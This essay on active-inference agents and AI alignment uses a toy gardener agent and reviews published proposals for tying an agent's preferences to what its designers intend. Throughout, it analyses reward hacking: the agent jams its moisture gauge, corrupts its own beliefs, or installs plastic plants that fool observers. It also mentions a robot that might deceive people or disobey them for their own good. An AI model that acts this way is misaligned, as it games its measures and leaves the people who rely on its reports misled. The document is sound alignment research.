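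Using the present forecast protects the agent only if that forecast is right. The two-state gardener also uses its present forecast, and it jams the gauge because it mistakenly expects wet soil. Even with a good model, the protection is weaker than the table suggests. An ordinary policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so its score doesn't depend on what the agent will believe along the way. "Overwrite, then water" predicts the same garden as "wait, then water", so the two tie, and the agent has no reason to choose or avoid corrupting its beliefs. But the agent plans again after each action. Once it has overwritten its belief, waiting appears to have zero risk, and it may never water.

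Sophisticated inference takes later beliefs into account. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the T-maze in which the agent can't switch arms after picking the winning or losing one. For each thing the cue might show, a sophisticated agent works out what it would then believe and scores the move it would make next. It can therefore predict that checking the cue first leads to a good choice.

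An agent that planned this way could also predict that overwriting its belief would stop it from watering, but the scoring would determine whether that counted against the plan. The recursion scores each later move from the belief the agent expects to hold at that point. In Friston and colleagues' scheme, those beliefs come from Bayesian updating, which can't produce a conviction that the evidence doesn't support. If the designer added an "overwrite" action and kept the same recursion, every step after the overwrite would score as almost perfect. To prevent this, the agent would have to predict its own actions from the corrupted belief and the soil's state from its present model.

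## Proposals for keeping preferences tied to their intended referents

An agent that never corrupts its own beliefs can still have a preferred state that stands for the wrong thing. The designer needs something outside the agent's list of states to connect the state labelled "wet soil" to the actual soil.

### Anchoring

One option is to fix a few preferences over hard-to-forge observations and let the agent learn its preferences over states from them. Kulveit guesses that evolution did something similar, fixing a few predictions about bodily signals and leaving the brain to learn the rest.

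Suppose the gardener's designer bases the goal on how the plants look a week later. Plants look healthy 90% of the time after wet soil and 10% of the time after dry soil, regardless of the gauge's condition. The agent can then infer preferred states from the preferred observation, healthy plants, which is the method *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* suggests. If the four states are equally likely to begin with, each wet state gets a preference of 0.45 and each dry state 0.05. Watering has a lower score (1.063) than jamming the gauge (2.996), so the agent waters.

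Anchoring also removes the labelling problem, because the agent works out its preferences using its own numbering of the states. The plants differ between wet and dry soil even when the gauge is jammed.

The method assumes that the anchor keeps tracking what the designer wants once the agent starts acting on it. Suppose the agent learns that it can put plastic plants, which always look healthy, in dry soil with an intact gauge. With five equally likely states, the plastic-plant state gets a preference of 0.333 and wet soil with an intact gauge gets 0.3. Installing plastic plants then scores 1.424, slightly better than watering at 1.468 (lower is better). The designer could stop the learning before the agent discovers plastic plants, but would then have to choose a preference for the new state by hand.

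### Learning preferences from experience

A more ambitious approach lets the agent learn its own preferences instead of fixing them in advance. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Friston and colleagues tried this on a small frozen lake containing a Frisbee and a hole. The agent counted the outcomes it met and came to prefer the more frequent ones. Some agents kept falling into the hole and came to prefer it, while others kept finding the Frisbee and preferred that. When the agent also learned its likelihood matrix, it explored the lake at first, then went straight to the hole after five trials.

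The paper counts a hole-seeking agent as a success because the aim was an agent that behaves consistently over time. That may be a reasonable aim for a model of an organism. But for a designer who wanted the agent to seek the Frisbee, the preference reliably refers to the wrong thing, a real hole.

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to neural networks. They trained a world model, froze it, and let the agent accumulate preferences over either latent states or a reward signal that it treated as an ordinary observation. In a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. Agents that started beside a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this partly to the model predicting the room well, so a better model would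 not have helped.

They acknowledge that their method removes the only clear way for a designer to tell the agent what to do, and they advise against using it where someone needs control, as in autonomous vehicles. They also warn that a poor model may produce preferences that don't match the observations. The algorithm makes this more likely because it counts the state that the model predicted before the latest image arrived, so a mistaken prediction can become part of the goal.

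### Whether learned preferences fit the likelihood matrix

Champion and colleagues left open whether learned preferences over states and observations would be compatible. For an agent that counts both, the answer depends on how well its model predicts. Let $f(o)$ be the frequency of each observation. Over a long run, the counts give

$$C_o(o) = f(o), \qquad C_s(s) = \sum_o f(o)\,P(s\mid o)$$

If the observations occur as often as the model predicts, $f(o)$ equals $P(o)$. The sum is then the model's $P(s)$, and multiplying it by A returns $f(o)$, so the two preferences are compatible.

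Learned preferences over observations and states need not match if the model is wrong. For example, the gardener's model has only "wet soil" and "dry soil", and the gauge is jammed. Under this model, no mixture of states can produce a "wet" reading more than 90% of the time. If the counts for the two readings start at 1, nine "wet" readings in a row raise the learned preference to 10/11, or 0.909, and no $C_s$ can match it. A designer could treat this mismatch as a warning that the model is missing something. Sajid and colleagues' agents would not reveal it, because each learned only one kind of preference.

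### Learning from experts

Learning preferences from demonstrations gives the designer back some control. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) connects this approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, and reports experiments in which an agent learned its preferences from experts. However good the expert is, it still matters which variable the preferences are defined over.

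Suppose an expert wets the soil ten times with an intact gauge, the gauge reads "wet" nine times, and the agent infers the state correctly each time. All counts start at 1.

| What the agent counts | Learned preference | G for water | G for jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 11/14 for wet soil with an intact gauge, 1/14 for each other state | 0.545 | 2.639 |
| Readings | 10/12 for "wet" | 0.353 | 0.182 |

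Given identical demonstrations, the agent that counts the states in them chooses to water, while the agent that counts the readings jams the gauge. Only the first agent keeps the information that the expert never jammed the gauge.

That agent depends on its model to infer the states correctly, and its learned preferences contain no information about situations the expert never faced. It assigns the same preference, 1/14, to both kinds of soil when the gauge is jammed. If the gauge were already jammed and watering always worked, the agent would have no reason to choose watering over waiting. The expert cared about the soil, but the demonstrations don't show whether the expert would still have cared if the gauge were jammed.

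### A mathematical First Law

An agent could try to learn the model behind a person's behaviour instead of copying the behaviour. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that learn the structure of their world, including the world models of the people in it. In the paper's version of active inference, a person's model contains their preferences, so an agent that learned the model would also learn what the person wants.

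They illustrate the idea with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first step is to define harm. If $d$ is the data a person has, consisting of states at the person's boundary with the world and internal states, then

$$\text{harm} = -\ln P(d)$$

where $P$ is the person's own model. Well-being is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Harm is therefore surprise, by the standards of the person's model.

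The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow harm through inaction. In their sketch, the robot's preferences cover a single variable, the person's harm $h$:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(h\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(h\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid h)]\big]$$

One proposal is to make $C(h)$ fall exponentially as harm increases. The robot still has to model many other things to predict $h$, but they affect its preferences only through $h$.

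The Second Law (obey orders) and the Third Law (protect your own existence) are meant to follow from the First. The robot is anchored by a fixed preference against harm, starts with flat preferences over everything else, and learns those from experience. Disobedience harms people, so it should learn to prefer obedience, and it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists, so it should learn to protect itself. Da Costa and colleagues expect the learned preferences to serve the First Law because the robot learns them by maximising model evidence. But the frozen-lake agents also learned preferences from their own behaviour, and some learned to prefer the hole. Learning from its own behaviour would serve the First Law only if planning under that law had already produced the right habits.

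Like the gardener's 0.9 preference for wet soil, the First Law rewards matching the preference distribution. Suppose harm can be 0, 1 or 2 nats and $C(h)$ is proportional to $e^{-h}$, giving preferences of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A policy certain to cause no harm has a risk of 0.408. A policy that produces the three harm levels with exactly those probabilities has zero risk, so the robot would prefer it even though it sometimes hurts people.

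### Where the person's variables come in

That formula doesn't match "wet soil" in the person's model with a state in the robot's. Da Costa and colleagues leave the robot's representation of the person to structure learning, which looks for the simplest accurate account of the available data. Data alone can't determine the order of the state labels, but relabelling leaves $P(d)$ unchanged if $d$ consists of observations, so the robot would calculate the same harm under any labelling.

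The formula avoids the labelling problem because it doesn't refer to the soil. Suppose the garden's owner expects the plants to look healthy with probability 0.95. Healthy-looking plants then cause a harm of 0.05 nats, and sick-looking ones cause 3.00. By this measure, plastic plants are as good as healthy real ones until the owner finds out. The robot again has a preference over observations, but they are now the owner's. Da Costa and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that a benevolent agent might still deceive people to improve their well-being.

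Defining harm as surprise also depends on treating expectations as preferences. If $P$ includes the person's forecasts, someone who has come to expect constant pain would count as harmed by relief. Separating forecasts from targets, as Champion and colleagues do, would avoid this, but the robot would then have to infer which parts of the person's model are forecasts and which are targets.

Da Costa and colleagues present this as a way of thinking about alignment and say that the required ability to represent agents with different models "remains to be developed". They cite AXIOM, a program that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that some of their structure-learning ideas work, though learning arcade games is a long way from learning a person's concepts. They also want to limit what such a robot can do until it understands people's interests better than people do, because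 the robot would sometimes disobey people for their own good.

### Predicting someone and caring about them

A later implementation tests a different part of the idea. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, put two agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's move and scores its own by

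$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the partner's result.

Agents that learned about their partners but had $\lambda$ = 0 almost never achieved mutual cooperation. Agents with the same ability to learn cooperated steadily when both had a high enough $\lambda$. So an accurate model of someone else does not make an agent care about them, and the designer has to add that concern separately.

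An agent with $\lambda$ = 0.6 also kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly and earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 per round. The payoffs explain why. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, an agent that looks one move ahead and ignores the value of information cooperates whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{1+q}{5}$$

The threshold is 0.4 against a partner that always cooperates and 0.2 against one that always defects, because the agent gives up less by cooperating with a defector and the defector gains more from it.

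Both agents in the experiment use the same four states, one for each combination of moves, and observe them directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether one agent can find the other's variables. Albarracin and colleagues describe agents with different kinds of model as a goal for later work. For such agents, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes an explicit "alignment map", which would translate one agent's state representations into the other's.

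### Models that people trust

The depression example from the pointers problem came with a proposal for agents whose models differ from ours. The AI would pursue people's values using whatever model those people believe tracks what they care about, rather than being forced to use their variables.

Suppose a psychiatrist who has also trained in philosophy and research psychology develops a new theory of depression that leads to better treatments. You might trust their judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you couldn't follow the theory. In your model, the psychiatrist's estimate is strongly correlated with the real level of depression. You could trust an AI's estimate in the same way, even if the AI had no single variable called "depression".

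The correlation has to be with the true value, as the person's model represents it, not with the person's estimate. In the garden, an agent that jams the gauge and reports "wet" will always agree with an owner who relies on the gauge. But an owner who understood what the agent had done would not treat its report as evidence about the soil.

This avoids the need for a perfect translation and lets the AI use a better model than ours. It assumes that people can tell which models are trustworthy, and that the AI won't manipulate them into trusting one. A confident charlatan may seem as reliable as the Nobel-winning psychiatrist. The proposal also has no algorithm yet. For an active inference agent, somebody would have to turn the owner's judgement into a rule for choosing among state spaces, since the usual rule is to choose the one that best explains the data.

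### When two models must share a variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that translation between two agents' latent variables is sometimes guaranteed. The agents make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. The first agent wants to be sure that its latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of whatever latent the second agent uses.

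Both latents must satisfy *mediation*, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent is known:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda) = P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)$$

The first agent can then have its guarantee exactly when $\Lambda$ also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either observable is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks give almost no further information about one another.

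The proof is short in the exact case. Given any value of the second agent's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. They are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they are constant. The second agent's latent therefore determines $\Lambda$. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, so $\Lambda$ would have to be a function of each.

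The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare. If mediation is exact and each observable leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, the other agent's latent leaves at most $2\varepsilon$ of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and asks whether heads or tails is more common. Knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits (0.08 nats) of uncertainty about the answer.

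### Natural latents in the garden

Suppose the gauge is known to be intact and the soil, which is equally likely to be wet or dry, doesn't change. If $X_1$ is one reading and $X_2$ is another, each leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the soil. The bound is then 0.650 nats, only slightly below the 0.693 nats of uncertainty without any readings. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead groups of 11 readings each, the bound falls to about 0.002 nats. Any other model that predicts the readings equally well and explains the link between the two groups must then contain soil moisture, or something that determines it.

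If the gauge may be jammed, the guarantee no longer applies to the soil. The natural latent is the rate at which the gauge reads "wet", and two long runs of readings show whether that rate is 90%, 10% or 100%. A jammed gauge always reads "wet", so the rate is the same whether the soil is wet or dry. The designer would need other observations, such as the plants in each half of the bed, so that either half could show the condition of the soil.

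A natural latent would also let the designer write preferences that survive changes to the agent's model. Let $g(s)$ be the soil condition that corresponds to the agent's state $s$. The designer can place the preference on the soil condition $w$ and calculate

$$\text{risk} = D_{KL}[Q(w\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(w)], \qquad Q(w\mid\pi) = \sum_{s:\,g(s)=w} Q(s\mid\pi)$$

When the engineer in the earlier example split wet soil into a hose state and a rain state, the score for watering rose from 0.762 to 1.316. Under this rule, both states count as wet soil, so the split doesn't change the score. The shared observations also determine the labels, because the designer can check which value of the latent goes with healthy plants.

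The guarantee covers only natural latents, and some of the things people value may not be natural latents. It also applies only while the two models agree about the observations. If the agent could fill both halves of the bed with plastic plants, the plants would no longer reveal the soil. Wentworth and Lorell add that people and AIs would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They prove their theorems but don't test them on a trained agent.

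### Conflicting preferences

These proposals all look for a single well-founded goal, but one posted online in January 2026 raises the possibility that inconsistent goals could protect an agent from gaming its own measures of success. In its example, a student wants to feel successful and so avoids applying to a prestigious university, because rejection would hurt. The student also wants to be someone a friend would consider successful, and feels guilty about not trying. The guilt leads the student to apply, and perhaps to achieve more real success.

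In the suggested model, the agent draws one of several preference distributions at random each time it acts. This works badly in the garden. Suppose one distribution favours a "wet" reading, the other favours healthy plants, and the agent always takes the best action under the one it draws. If each is equally likely, the chance that it goes ten days without jamming the gauge is one in 1,024. Adding the scores together is safer, as with the gardener's second gauge, because a low score on one measure can then rule out an action that only the other favours. The author intends to formalise the idea and has not yet tested it.

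A reader suggested that people don't constantly fool themselves because they care about their internal measures staying close to what those measures represent, which is a simpler explanation. This can be written as a preference. The gardener keeps its original 0.99 preference for a "wet" reading and gains a preference of 0.9 for the reading to match the soil. An intact gauge matches the soil 90% of the time, so watering still scores 0.957. A jammed gauge over dry soil never matches it, so the score for jamming rises from 0.010 to 2.313. The agent chooses the lower score and waters.

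However, the agent has to judge the match using its own model. The two-state gardener has learned that jamming wets the soil, so it expects the reading to match the soil 90% of the time after either action. Watering scores 0.957 and jamming scores 0.470, so it jams the gauge and believes that the gauge is accurate.
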